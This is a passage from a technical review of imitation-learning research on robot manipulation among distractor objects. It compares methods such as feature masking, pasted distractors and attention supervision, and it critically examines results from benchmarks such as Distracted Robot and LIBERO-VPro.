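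The six distractors also never moved, so a mask could exclude them by switching off the cells where they stood. That would not work for a mug that might appear anywhere, including in the cells where the target can start.

Two ablations (tests that remove or replace part of a method) help separate the effects of training and search. With a random mask instead of the best one, the policy completed 48% of transfers on the table without distractors. Training with random masks therefore accounts for 25 of the 59 percentage points that Causal-ACT gained over ACT, and the search accounts for the other 34. Training with random masks resembles dropout, a standard technique that switches off random features during training so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

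With all features switched on, success fell to 2%, and the arm touched the cube in 10% of attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because the policy receives too much irrelevant information and because it never trained with so many features on. The second reason is far more convincing, since ordinary ACT also uses every feature and still completed 23% of transfers in the same scene.

A random mask over 153,600 features switches on about 76,800 of them, with a standard deviation of 196, so a mask that switches on every feature is far outside the range of those used in training. MountainCar has three features, so one random mask in eight switches them all on. De Haan and colleagues found that switching on every feature after training with random masks improved results in MountainCar, though less than their search did.

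### Varying the cubes' number, colour and position

Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary ACT on varied scenes, a method known as domain randomisation. Each training scene had between one and six distractors, in varying colours and positions. The probability of i distractors was

P(i) = iᵏ / (1ᵏ + 2ᵏ + 3ᵏ + 4ᵏ + 5ᵏ + 6ᵏ)

With k = 0, every number of distractors from one to six is equally likely. As k increases, higher numbers become more common, until every scene has six. The table shows the results of tests without distractors, a condition that never occurred in training. It also gives the share of sparse training scenes, calculated from the formula.

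| Training scenes | Scenes with three or fewer distractors | Touched cube | Lifted cube | Completed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed cubes | 0% | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Always six, varied (k → ∞) | 0% | 75% | 59% | 34% |
| k = 6 | 1% | 87% | 70% | 48% |
| k = 3 | 8% | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| One to six equally often (k = 0) | 50% | 100% | 98% | 91% |

The first two rows both have six distractors in every scene, so the difference between them, only 11 points, shows the effect of varying colour and position alone. The Wilson intervals for 150 rollouts, roughly 17 to 30% and 27 to 42%, overlap slightly and don't account for variation between training runs. Varying the number of distractors as well raised success by another 57 points.

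The policy trained with k = 0 also did better than Causal-ACT, by 91% to 82%. Chen and colleagues argue that their method needs less data and no manual design of training scenes, but it does need 50 scored attempts by the trained policy. In simulation, both approaches take little work, because a script supplies the demonstrations and the simulator can score the attempts. On a real robot, someone would have to supervise and score the attempts, whereas the alternative is to add and remove a few objects between demonstrations that the team has to record anyway. In *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024), training with distractors also helped a policy on an uncluttered table, and it raised success among distractors from 30% to 70%.

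### A learned correlation or an unfamiliar scene?

Chen and colleagues conclude that ACT had learned spurious correlations between the distractors and the task. This can't be literally true of the cubes' colours and positions, because they never varied in the demonstrations and so couldn't correlate with anything. The demonstrations therefore don't determine how the policy responds when those colours or positions change.

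The same reasoning applies to the number of distractors. Suppose the red cube is at x, the scene contains n distractors, and the policy computes

a = x + vn + b

Every demonstration has six distractors (n = 6), so any value of v gives zero error as long as b = −6v. When the distractors are removed, the action becomes x − 6v, so if v is 0.4 cm, the gripper closes 2.4 cm away from the cube. Varying the distractors' colours and positions doesn't constrain v if there are always six of them. If their number varies, only v = 0 fits every demonstration, and the policy then also works with no distractors.

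This simple model matches the order of the results, but fixed cubes can also affect a policy in ways that involve correlation. The network could use them as landmarks and encode the red cube's position relative to them, which predicts the action. The arms also hide some cubes as they pass over, so the visible part of a cube can reveal where an arm is. But cubes that move between demonstrations are poor landmarks, and the policy trained with six moving cubes still completed only 34% of transfers. Landmarks and hidden cubes therefore probably explain only a small part of the collapse.

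Each patch of the test scene may also have been familiar to that policy, since the six cubes moved around and could leave a given patch of table bare in many demonstrations. Only the absence of distractors from the whole table was new, so the failure probably involves the policy's response to the scene as a whole. However, Chen and colleagues give no results for this policy in scenes with six cubes. It may have been weaker in general, since moving clutter is harder to learn from, and it touched the red cube less often than the policy trained with fixed cubes.

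The results also don't show whether the improvement comes from more variety in the number of distractors or from training scenes that are closer to the test scene. Lowering k both increases the variety and makes nearly empty tables more common. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to closeness. Training with six to eleven distractors, each number equally likely, would help settle this, because the number would vary as much as it does with one to six, but the scenes would be further from an empty table. If success on the empty table stayed near 91%, variety would be the better explanation.

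### Where did the mask search take place?

Chen and colleagues don't state whether the six distractors were present during the search's 50 attempts. They report only that they followed de Haan and colleagues' method of running the policy and recording its reward. Whether the distractors were present affects how to interpret the comparison with ACT.

If the distractors were present, relying on them would not have hurt a policy's performance. ACT itself completed 89% of transfers in that scene, so a mask that ignores the distractors would probably have earned little extra reward during the search. De Haan and colleagues didn't have this problem because the number on the screen reflected the policy's own mistakes. A policy that depended on the number played badly even when the game was unchanged.

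If the search took place on the table without distractors, the rewards would have favoured masks that work there. That would explain the 34 points gained over a random mask, but it would also make the comparison with ACT unfair, because Causal-ACT would have had 50 scored attempts in the test scene and ACT none. A fairer test would give ACT the same 50 attempts, for example to choose between versions saved during training. The method could still be useful to someone who can test the robot in its new surroundings, but it would not have learned to ignore distractors using only the original scene.

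The 25 points from training with random masks don't depend on the answer, because the policy with a random mask involved no search.

### Masks that need no trials

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose which features to mask without using rewards or querying the expert. They start each demonstration from a random state. They mask a feature unless some variable of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature's value in the first image and to the expert's actions over the next few steps. They prove that this almost never masks a feature the expert uses, given unlimited demonstrations, starting states that cover every possibility, and certain other assumptions.

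Pfrommer and colleagues note that a constant starting state would be statistically independent of everything, so their test would find no causes. In the scene with six fixed cubes, the test would therefore mask the distractors, which happens to be correct. But it would also mask a receptacle that stood in the same place in every demonstration, although the robot needs to know where to put the object. Distinguishing the receptacle from the distractors requires moving them.

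The experiments used only two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a point with a two-jointed arm. In both, the irrelevant item was again a marker of the previous action. The method clearly improved on plain imitation and did almost as well as covering the marker by hand, though a gap remained in the reaching task.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) trains the policy to attend evenly to all objects, which avoids having to choose a mask. Pfrommer and colleagues object that this only weakens the influence of an irrelevant feature.

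A policy can also learn a mask from the imitation loss itself, as *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) proposes. The network multiplies the features by a weight matrix learned together with the policy. The weights in each row sum to one, so increasing the weight on one feature leaves less for the others. The features include bounding boxes around the objects, which a recognition model can supply without information about which objects matter.

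In Parekh and colleagues' simulated tasks, the distractors start in random positions, so the demonstrations show that these positions are irrelevant. In these familiar scenes, the policy with the mask did better than all four alternatives in every task. Competition for weight might also reduce the weight on a distractor that never moves, because its constant features use up weight without helping to predict the action, but Parekh and colleagues didn't test this.

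Their harder test changed the table, the lighting and the appearance of the blocks. Every policy's success rate fell by at least 45%, and the success rate of the policy with the mask almost halved. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to features of the whole image, which the network received along with the boxes. The mask suppressed most of these features but left some with small weights, and the new lighting and table probably changed them drastically. They also warn that an irrelevant feature can correlate with the action by chance in a small dataset, and the mask may then keep it. Their tests on a real arm used only 20 to 25 demonstrations per task.

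## Experiments that add look-alike objects to policies trained in clean scenes

When Chen and colleagues removed the distractors, ACT had no wrong object to grasp. The opposite experiment is to train a policy in clean scenes and then add objects. The result depends heavily on which objects are added.

In an early test, distractors did little harm to policies whose image features came from networks trained to reconstruct hidden patches of video frames. In *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm on five tasks at a study desk, such as closing a drawer and throwing away a bag of chips, with 20 demonstrations of each. They then tried five distractors on two of the tasks, ranging from a green textbook in place of a purple one to a cartoon playing on a tablet in the middle of the workspace.

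Karamcheti and colleagues call this evaluation limited. A textbook or tablet in the background doesn't give the robot a plausible alternative to grasp instead of the target. Their score also gave a quarter of a point each for reaching the object, interacting with it, transporting it and completing the task, so an average of 0.5 could mean that half the attempts succeeded or that every attempt stopped halfway.

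Chavan and colleagues chose distractors that resemble the target and scored each stage of the task separately. They trained ACT on two simulated tasks, using 100 scripted demonstrations per task without distractors. In both tasks, the robot picks up an object from a random position and puts it in a receptacle. The receptacle stays in the same place in one task and moves between attempts in the other. The test scenes add extra objects or receptacles, called competitors, that match the real one in colour, shape or neither. Each simulated success rate again comes from 600 rollouts.

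In clean scenes, ACT completed 98.5% of attempts with the fixed receptacle and 99.7% with the moving one. In a mixed scene with six competitors (one object and one receptacle of each type), its success rate fell to 39.5% with the fixed receptacle and 14.0% with the moving one.

### Which stage fails

The success rate is a product of three rates:

P(success) = P(pick) × P(lift | pick) × P(place | pick, lift)

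The bar means "given that", so the last factor is the share of correct placements among attempts in which the robot had already picked and lifted the right object. With three objects of the target's colour and a moving receptacle, the factors are 39.2%, 93.8% and 95.5%, as in the opening example, which multiply to 35%. If ACT had always picked the right object and the later rates had stayed the same, it would have completed 90% of attempts.

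Two extra receptacles of the right shape had the opposite effect. ACT still picked the right object in 97.5% of attempts, but its rate of correct placement fell to 33.9%. Choosing at random among three receptacles would give 33.3%, so ACT apparently chose a receptacle by shape alone. With four objects of the same colour, ACT's picking rate of 39.2% was above the 25% expected from random choice, so something besides colour must have helped it a little.

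Chavan and colleagues conclude that ACT could still manipulate objects but chose the wrong ones. In the failures that Chen and colleagues recorded, by contrast, the arm usually touched the right cube and then failed to lift it or pass it on. The evidence for Chavan and colleagues' conclusion is limited because the rates for later steps come only from attempts in which ACT picked the right object. Those may have been the easier scenes, for example ones with the competitors far from the target. Counting how often the robot lifted the wrong object and placed it properly would test the conclusion more directly.

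Large policies sometimes fail in ways that don't fit this account. In their cluttered scenes, Rasouli and colleagues saw one robot pass over the correct can without reaching for it, and another repeatedly grasp and release the correct can without lifting it.

The mixed scene also shows how much easier it is to place an object in a fixed receptacle. With the moving receptacle, ACT placed the object correctly 33.3% of the time after lifting the right one. Dividing the overall success rate of 14.0% by this figure implies that ACT lifted the right object about 42% of the time, assuming both figures come from the same rollouts. If picking was equally hard with the fixed receptacle, ACT would have placed the object correctly about 94% of the time after lifting it, despite the three extra receptacles. When the receptacle never moves, a policy can learn where to send the arm without finding the receptacle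 in the image.

### Three remedies and a loss function

The simplest remedy changes only the training images. Chavan and colleagues paste pictures of extra objects into the clean demonstrations and keep the recorded actions. This requires no new recordings and adds examples of red objects that the demonstrator leaves alone, which clean demonstrations lack. However, the recorded actions are still correct only if the demonstrator wouldn't have had to steer around the pasted objects. Pasting can therefore teach a policy which object to choose, but not how to avoid collisions.

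Another remedy adjusts the transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each image cell contributes to the predicted actions. A transformer computes several sets of these weights, called heads. The team trains one head to concentrate on the object while the arm picks it up and on the receptacle while the arm places it.

The last remedy gives the policy an extra input, or prompt, which is a small cropped picture showing what the target object or receptacle looks like but not where it is. A phase predictor, trained together with the policy, estimates whether the arm is picking or placing and selects the matching picture. In simulation, the simulator supplies the crops and object outlines. For the real arm, a person marks the target once, and SAM 2, a pretrained model that outlines objects in images and video, produces the crop.

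The complete method, which uses all three remedies, minimises

L = L_ACT + λ_φ L_φ + λ₊(1 − ⟨A, M_φ⟩) + λ₋⟨A, M_d⟩

L_ACT is ACT's usual loss and L_φ is the phase predictor's. A is the supervised head's attention, which sums to 1 over the image. The mask M_φ marks the object or receptacle that matters in the current phase, and M_d marks the pasted distractors. ⟨A, M⟩ is the share of attention inside a mask M. The constants λ_φ, λ₊ and λ₋ weight the terms.

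Suppose the head puts 70% of its attention on the target, 20% on distractors and 10% on the background. The last two terms of the loss are then 0.3λ₊ and 0.2λ₋. Moving ten points of attention from the background to the target lowers the loss by 0.1λ₊, while moving them from distractors to the target lowers it by 0.1(λ₊ + λ₋). Training therefore pushes attention away from distractors more strongly than from the background. The policy needs the masks only during training but needs the pictures whenever the robot runs.

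### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The table shows success in the mixed scene.

| Policy | Simulation, fixed receptacle | Simulation, moving receptacle | Real arm, fixed receptacle | Real arm, moving receptacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT | 39.5% | 14.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pasted distractors only | 100% | 64.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Complete method | 94.5% | 88.5% | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

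Pasting alone solved the fixed-receptacle task in simulation, even though the training data included none of the competitor objects used in testing. The policy trained this way receives no more information at run time than standard ACT, so its improvement must come from training.

The complete method did better with the moving receptacle because it placed objects more reliably. After lifting the right object, it always placed it correctly, while the policy trained with pasting alone did so 66.3% of the time. Dividing the overall rates by these figures, as before, gives a success rate for picking and lifting of about 97% with pasting alone and 88.5% with the complete method. The additions therefore seem to have made picking slightly worse, which is consistent with the fixed-receptacle results of 100% for pasting alone and 94.5% for the complete method.

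It isn't clear which addition improved the placing. Chavan and colleagues also evaluated pasting with attention supervision and no pictures, but they give no success rate for that version. The pictures show the policy what the right receptacle looks like, so part of the gain may come from this extra information.

The real robot was a UR3e, a small industrial arm. In clean scenes, standard ACT and the complete method performed about equally well. Each succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with the fixed receptacle. With the moving one, standard ACT succeeded 16 times and the complete method 15.

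Physical clutter evidently harmed standard ACT more than simulated clutter did. A policy with a 39.5% success rate would fail all twenty trials in only about one of every 23,000 sets of twenty. The simulation results correctly showed which policy would do better, but they understated how badly standard ACT would do. The team didn't test pasting alone on the real arm, so its perfect score in simulation may not hold there.

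### The least disturbed policy was not the best

Chavan and colleagues also compared the three networks internally by recording the state of the decoder, the part of the transformer that produces actions, in matching scenes with and without distractors. The table gives the results for the moving receptacle.

| Measurement | Standard ACT | Pasted distractors only | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|
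| Shift caused by distractors during placing | 0.1993 | 0.0011 | 0.0125 |
| Difference between picking and placing, relative to clean scenes | 13.1% | 94.8% | 108.5% |
| Separation of left and right receptacle positions | 0.0095 | 0.0889 | 0.2037 |
| Correct placement after lifting | 33.3% | 66.3% | 100% |

The shift is a cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two states, so the three values correspond to angles of about 37, 3 and 9 degrees. Distractors changed standard ACT's state considerably but hardly changed the state of the policy trained with pasting alone.

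The next row compares the decoder's average state during picking with its average during placing. In standard ACT, distractors removed most of the difference, so the state no longer clearly reflected which phase the arm was in. Both modified policies kept the difference.

The separation is a silhouette score. For each recorded state, let a be its average distance to other states with the receptacle on the same side, and b its average distance to states with the receptacle on the opposite side. The score is the average of

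(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 if the two groups are far apart and near 0 if they overlap. The best policy scores 0.2037, which is a modest separation but more than twice the score for pasting alone.

The policy least disturbed by distractors wasn't the best at placing, because its state carried less information about the receptacle's position. In the extreme case, a network that produced the same state for every image would show no shift when distractors were added, but it could never find a receptacle that moves. Resistance to distractors is useful only if the state still changes with the receptacle's position.

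The pasting-only policy's state was almost the same with and without distractors, so its actions were probably similar too. It may therefore misplace many objects even in a clean scene, in which case the remaining failures come from poor localisation and not from clutter. This is a guess, because Chavan and colleagues report no clean-scene result for this policy.

The paper describes the internal measurements as correlational. The three policies rank in the same order on separation and correct placement, but two unrelated rankings of three items would match by chance one time in six. The complete method also had the picture of the receptacle, which could have improved both separation and placement.

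### Swapping the picture

In a separate test, the robot had to select a cup, and the team replaced the picture of the target with a picture of a distractor. The policy then selected the distractor in 35 to 91% of attempts, compared with 0 to 1% before the change.

Swapping the cropped picture gives stronger evidence than a map of the network's attention because it shows how changing that one input affects what the robot does. The complete method trains one head to attend to the target, so a map of that head will show the target whether or not the robot's actions depend on it. The crop contains no coordinates, so the policy must have used the object's appearance to find it in the full image.

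In some conditions the policy selected the pictured distractor only about a third of the time, so the picture doesn't fully control the choice. The test also can't show why standard ACT fails, because standard ACT receives no picture. In *ResCue*, Tang, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a policy that receives a mask marking the target's position. They too altered the cue while the policy was running, and found that correct guidance mattered for its performance.

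In 2020, Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi introduced a method that uses a person's gaze to point out the target and suppress visual distractions. They extended it in *Memory-based gaze prediction in deep imitation learning for robot manipulation* (2022). The operator controls the arm while watching its camera images in a headset, and an eye tracker records where the operator looks. A network learns to predict this gaze point from the images. In the 2022 version, the policy receives the gaze position, the state of the arm and a crop of 64 by 64 pixels around the predicted point. The crop covers one sixteenth of the full image and excludes most distractors.

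The method needs no labelled objects, and gaze shows which object the person intends to use. Kim and colleagues report that policies using the whole image fail when several objects are present, so they left such a policy out of their 2022 experiment.

With cropping, the network that predicts the gaze has to choose the target. In the 2022 task, the robot moved a green apple from one plate to another and then had to put a red apple on the plate where the green one had been. A gaze network without memory predicted a gaze on the correct plate in only 50.6% of cases, about the same as guessing between two plates. With this network, the robot completed the last step in 33.3% of 21 trials, compared with 66.7% for the best version with memory.

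*EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) reports the same dependence in a newer system that directs its own camera gaze. With colourful distractors scattered on the table, the robot reached for the correct object when looking at it and mostly missed when looking elsewhere. Its first grasp still succeeded significantly more often than that of a policy with a wrist camera.

### Is colour really the stronger cue?

Chavan and colleagues found that colour most affects which object ACT selects, while shape most affects which receptacle it selects. They caution that this holds only for the objects they tested and that they didn't fully counterbalance colour and shape. In a counterbalanced test, every colour would appear with every shape, and each combination would serve equally often as target and as competitor. Without this, the result could reflect the particular objects used. For example, the small objects' shapes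 may have been hard to tell apart in the image, while the receptacles' shapes were easy to see.

A test with more varied targets supports the result for objects. Kabir, He and colleagues (2026), in *WorldAug*, fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up eight blocks in three colours and three shapes, then added distractors that matched the target in either colour or shape. With the target near a familiar position, success with one distractor was 85.7% if it shared the target's colour and 92.9% if it shared the shape. With six distractors, the rates fell to 20.8% for shared colour and 77.8% for shared shape. The 20.8% rate is close to the 14% expected from choosing at random among the seven objects, so this policy, too, behaved almost as if it chose by colour alone.

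The policy's training data had included up to eleven distractors at once, some of them the same colour as the target. Varied clutter in training therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy learns to use shape. The kind of distractor mattered more than the number, since the same policy succeeded in 66.7% of attempts with all eleven other objects on the table, most of which differed in colour from the target. The colour and shape tests were small, with 432 rollouts spread over 16 conditions. Among the twelve listed objects, at most three others share a given target's colour, so the tests with six same-colour distractors must have used duplicates or additional objects.

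Chavan and colleagues tried to extend their account to π0.5, with less convincing results. They fine-tuned it on 231 recordings of a procedure for handling medical instruments, in which the instrument's visible state determines the correct destination. A version trained with a visual highlight on the destination made 10 of 10 choices correctly with the highlight and 5 of 10 without it, and completed every other step in both conditions. But the instruction still referred to a highlighted destination after the team removed the highlight, so the policy could only guess unless it had learned the rule from the instrument's state. Another version made all ten choices correctly without a highlight, but its instructions specified left or right.

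Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence about π0.5 in *Veo-Act*. In simulation, they placed the target in the same position with and without a nearby object of similar colour and shape, such as a potato next to a mango. The policy completed 29 of 30 attempts without the look-alike and 12 of 30 with it. In the 30 attempts with the look-alike, it reached the right object first in 14 and completed 12 of those, so most of the drop again came from choosing the wrong object. Zhang and colleagues designed these scenes to expose π0.5's weaknesses, so the rates don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary clutter.

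They also found that a distractor doesn't have to resemble the target to cause failures. In another test, the target was outside the wrist camera's view, while a randomly chosen object was inside it. Success fell from 29 of 30 with the target alone to 10 of 30 with the other object present. The target started in the same position in both conditions, so its absence from the wrist camera's view can't explain the difference. On a real robot, the wrist-camera policy tested in *EyeRobot 2.0* made a similar error, often reaching for the largest or most distinct object in view.

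## Benchmarks that measure how clutter affects large pretrained policies

Two early benchmarks compared distractors with other changes to the scene, one factor at a time, and ranked distractors very differently. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested an RT-1-type policy on a real robot that picked named objects from a countertop. New distractors lowered its success rate from 91.7% to 80.6%, while a new table texture lowered it to 52.8% and a new camera angle to 45.8%. Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, tested five models on 20 simulated tasks and found that the number of distractors, the lighting and the target's colour were the three most harmful of 14 factors. The training scenes probably explain much of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues' policy had learned to pick objects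 from among others, and the test only replaced those others with new ones, whereas Pumacay and colleagues trained their models without distractors. The 80.6% figure is also imprecise, since it comes from 29 successes in 36 attempts, with a Wilson interval of 65 to 90%.

### Six thousand cluttered scenes

Both benchmarks treat distractors as one factor, so their rankings don't distinguish a crowded table from a table with one confusing object. *Distracted Robot*, by Rasouli and colleagues, instead uses a graded measure of clutter. The measure is based on feature congestion, a score from the psychology of vision that rises with local variation in an image's colour, contrast and orientation at several scales. A single image misses objects hidden behind others, so the measure combines scores from the robot's camera and a camera directly above the table.

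They placed between 1 and 12 objects, drawn from a set of 61, on the tables of six SIMPLER tasks, and excluded any distractor that would make the instruction ambiguous. They discarded scenes in which the robot couldn't grasp the target or could see less than half of it, then sorted the rest by clutter score and sampled 6,000 evenly from low to high. In the table, "clean success" means completing the task without touching any distractor.

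| Policy | Original scenes | Cluttered scenes | Touched a distractor | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 17.3% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA | 53.3% | 26.2% | 59.0% | 7.0% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 68.4% | 8.4% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 87.2% | 10.2% |

Octo and OpenVLA attempted only the tasks that matched their training data, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others. Among the three policies that attempted all the tasks, SpatialVLA lost 35 percentage points, CogACT 26 and π0 24.

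Success generally fell as the clutter score rose. SpatialVLA dropped early, while π0 and CogACT declined, levelled off and then declined again in the most cluttered scenes. The score is therefore useful for predicting average performance over random scenes, but not for predicting which particular scene will cause a policy to fail, because it ignores which object is the target. For example, a table full of red objects would tend to get a lower score than a table of mixed objects because its colours vary less, yet distractors of the target's colour were the hardest for small ACT policies.

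### Partly hidden targets and collisions

Rasouli and colleagues also divide the results by whether a distractor partly hid the target. For π0 they list 34.6% without occlusion and 12.4% with it, and they conclude that success is much lower when the target is partly hidden. But these two numbers add up to π0's overall success rate of 47.0%. The same holds for every other policy, to within rounding, if OpenVLA's implausible 0.920 is a misprint for 0.092. The columns therefore give successes as shares of all scenes, not success rates for each condition. If a distractor partly hid the target in a quarter of the scenes, for example, π0 would have succeeded in 50% of those and 46% of the others.

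Their plot of success against the hidden fraction of the target is better evidence that occlusion matters. Success falls steeply for all the policies until about 20% occlusion, then levels off, and π0 holds up better than CogACT beyond that point.

Collisions are harder to interpret. A rollout counts as successful even if the arm knocks something over. In the table, π0 completed 45% of the rollouts in which it touched a distractor and 58% of those in which it didn't. The rates were 43% and 80% for CogACT, and 23% and 27% for SpatialVLA.

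Obstruction therefore probably causes some of the loss. The comparison can't show how much, because grasping the wrong object also counts as touching a distractor, and scenes that lead to contact may be harder for other reasons.

When π0 failed to reach the target, its gripper's closest approach was sometimes more than half a metre away, which suggests that it was heading for something else. CogACT usually got closer but then failed to grasp the target more often, in 39.5% of scenes compared with 28.7% for π0. Two policies with almost the same success rate can therefore need different improvements.

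### Why success levels off after five distractors

Success rates fall with the first few distractors but stay roughly constant beyond five. Rasouli and colleagues keep distractors a minimum distance from the target and discard scenes that hide too much of it, so additional objects mostly fill the rest of the table. The constant rates therefore don't show that the policies can cope with dense clutter.

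Random selection of distractors could also produce a plateau. If each distractor has a 30% chance of being one that the policy mistakes for the target, a scene with five distractors contains at least one such object 83% of the time, and a scene with twelve does so 99% of the time. Most of the performance drop would therefore come from the first few objects, even though the policy handles the later ones no better.

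### Do policies fail in the same scenes?

At least one of π0, CogACT and SpatialVLA succeeded in about 67% of the cluttered scenes, while the best single policy succeeded in 48%. Rasouli and colleagues infer that the policies have complementary strengths and state that CogACT shares only about 45% of its successes with π0.

The 45% doesn't fit the other figures. If π0 and CogACT succeed in 47% and 48% of scenes, and at least one of the three policies succeeds in only 67%, then π0 and CogACT must both succeed in at least 28% of scenes, which is 58% of CogACT's successes. The 45% is more likely a share of the scenes that at least one of the three policies solved, which would mean that both succeed in about 30% of all scenes. If their successes were independent, both would succeed in 23%. Their successes therefore overlap somewhat more than expected by chance, but each policy also solves many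 scenes that the other fails. Some of this difference could be luck, because a policy may fail in a scene on one attempt and succeed on another.

In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger overlap among the successes of three newer policies in 1,000 cluttered scenes. All three succeeded in 38 scenes, compared with about 5.5 expected if they had succeeded independently. The policies had all trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations, and Guru and colleagues suspect that the shared data matter more than the differences in design. However, some scenes are easier for any robot, which would produce a similar overlap.

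### Physical trials and fine-tuning among distractors

For their physical test, Rasouli and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 42 demonstrations of each of four skills, with no distractors on the table. They then tested nine variations of each skill with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 distractors, for a total of 216 trials. Success again tended to fall as the clutter score rose. When they divided the trials into eight levels of clutter, collisions and failed grasps increased markedly from the third level. Each level contains 27 trials on average, so the margin of error for a success rate near one half is about 18 percentage points either way, and the small reversals between neighbouring levels may be noise.

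The team then recorded 45 more demonstrations per skill with distractors present, in arrangements that differed from those in the test. Fine-tuning on the larger set raised overall success from 47% to 65% and success without collisions from 33% to 48%. The share of trials with a collision fell from 38% to 27%, and failed grasps fell from 29% to 23%.

With 216 trials per policy, the Wilson intervals for overall success are 40 to 54% and 58 to 71%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the second policy had about twice as many demonstrations as the first, which may account for some of the gain. A fair control would add 45 demonstrations per skill on a clear table. Rasouli and colleagues doubt that adding data will be enough on its own, because the gain was limited even with a fixed set of distractor types. However, they tried only one amount of distractor data, so their results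 are weak evidence about what a larger amount would do.

### A distractor in the target's old place

In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), which applies six kinds of distractor to the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, the kind matters more than the number. Four kinds each share one property with the target: category, colour, shape or affordance (what one can do with it). The fifth stands where the target used to be, and the sixth blocks the arm's usual path. The team tested three VLAs and three world-action models (policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change), all trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations.

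The table gives success rates for five of them, each from 400 rollouts. The sixth, π0, averaged 61.3% over the six kinds of distractor.

| Distractor | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA | LaWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Same category | 80.0% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Same colour | 92.8% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Same shape | 88.5% | 91.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
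| Same affordance | 93.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 86.8% | 94.3% |
| In the target's old place | 4.3% | 22.3% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| On the arm's usual path | 31.8% | 36.0% | 38.5% | 47.5% | 34.8% |

A distractor with the target's colour, shape or affordance lowers the success rate by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points, while one placed where the target used to be lowers it by 75 to 94. When the distractor was in the target's old place, the gripper was also far more likely to touch it without ever touching the target than when the distractor shared the target's colour or shape.

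Other tests in the same benchmark make reliance on remembered positions more plausible. When the team masked the target in the camera images, the six models still succeeded in 81 to 93% of attempts on average. These averages include masks that covered only a quarter of the target or appeared only during part of the task, so the target was sometimes still visible. Still, hiding the gripper hurt performance far more than hiding the target. A robot that relies on a remembered position for the soup tin can reach for it without seeing it, but it still needs to see where its gripper is.

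In the physical repeat, the team tested two of the models on two tasks with a Franka arm, running ten trials of each model per task and condition. With the scene unchanged, π0.5 succeeded in all 20 trials and LaWAM in 16 of 20. When the team moved the target to a nearby position and put a distractor in its old place, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 20 trials and LaWAM in none. Drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few trials.

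### Moving the target without adding anything

These experiments move the target and also put another object in its old place. *LIBERO-VPro* has no condition that moves the target alone, in simulation or on the physical arm. The contact records can't show whether the new object influenced the policy, because an arm that repeats a memorised movement will hit whatever is at the end of it either way.

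LIBERO-PRO has the same difficulty in its main position test, which swaps the target or another task object with a second object from a fixed list. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that the LIBERO-PRO release also contains a lesser-known test, not included in the leaderboard, that shifts only the object to be picked. The shifts range from 7 to 35 centimetres. OpenVLA and π0 fail once the target has moved more than 14 centimetres, and π0.5 fails beyond 28.

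*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models separately on added objects and on moved targets. One set of scenes added objects that the models had never seen, drawn from 416 types, and another changed only the target's position and orientation. For π0, π0-fast, UniVLA, WorldVLA and RIPT-VLA, the added objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a great deal. Moving the target is therefore enough to make many policies fail, even with no distractor in its old place.

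Fei and colleagues first interpret the small effect of added objects as a sign that the models focus on the target. Later they conclude that the models rely on remembered positions. This explanation fits both results better, because a policy that goes to the usual place regardless of what the cameras show will ignore new objects and also miss a target that has moved.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports a more extreme case in which models carry out the usual grasping movement after the target has disappeared from the scene. The paper cautions that this behaviour alone doesn't prove memorisation. A policy has to output some movement even when its target is missing, and its training included no example of stopping.

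The distractor itself may cause some of π0.5's failures. When Ide and colleagues moved only the target, π0.5 still succeeded in up to 89.5% of attempts. In *LIBERO-VPro*, with another object in the target's old place, it succeeded in only 22.3%. The two tests differ in their tasks, in how often the policy updates its view and possibly in how far the target moved, so the comparison is only suggestive. Testing identical target positions with and without an object in the old place would show whether the object contributes to the failures.

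The headline scores of *LIBERO-Plus* are less useful for measuring the effect of clutter because its "layout" category mixes added objects with moved targets. Together, these changes lowered the ten models' scores by 15 to 61 percentage points in Fei and colleagues' first analysis. The final version of the benchmark also leaves out altered tasks that all or most of the models could solve, so its scores exaggerate how often an ordinary change causes failure. Ide and colleagues also found strings of technical parameters in the benchmark's instructions, which are another source of error.

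Newer models do better overall. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 scores 84.6% across all seven kinds of change, compared with 71.4% for the next-best model. The paper's own model loses 21.3 points when the layout changes. According to its designers, this happens because the part of the network that produces movements adapts poorly to unfamiliar object positions.

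### How a nearly fixed layout hides reliance on colour

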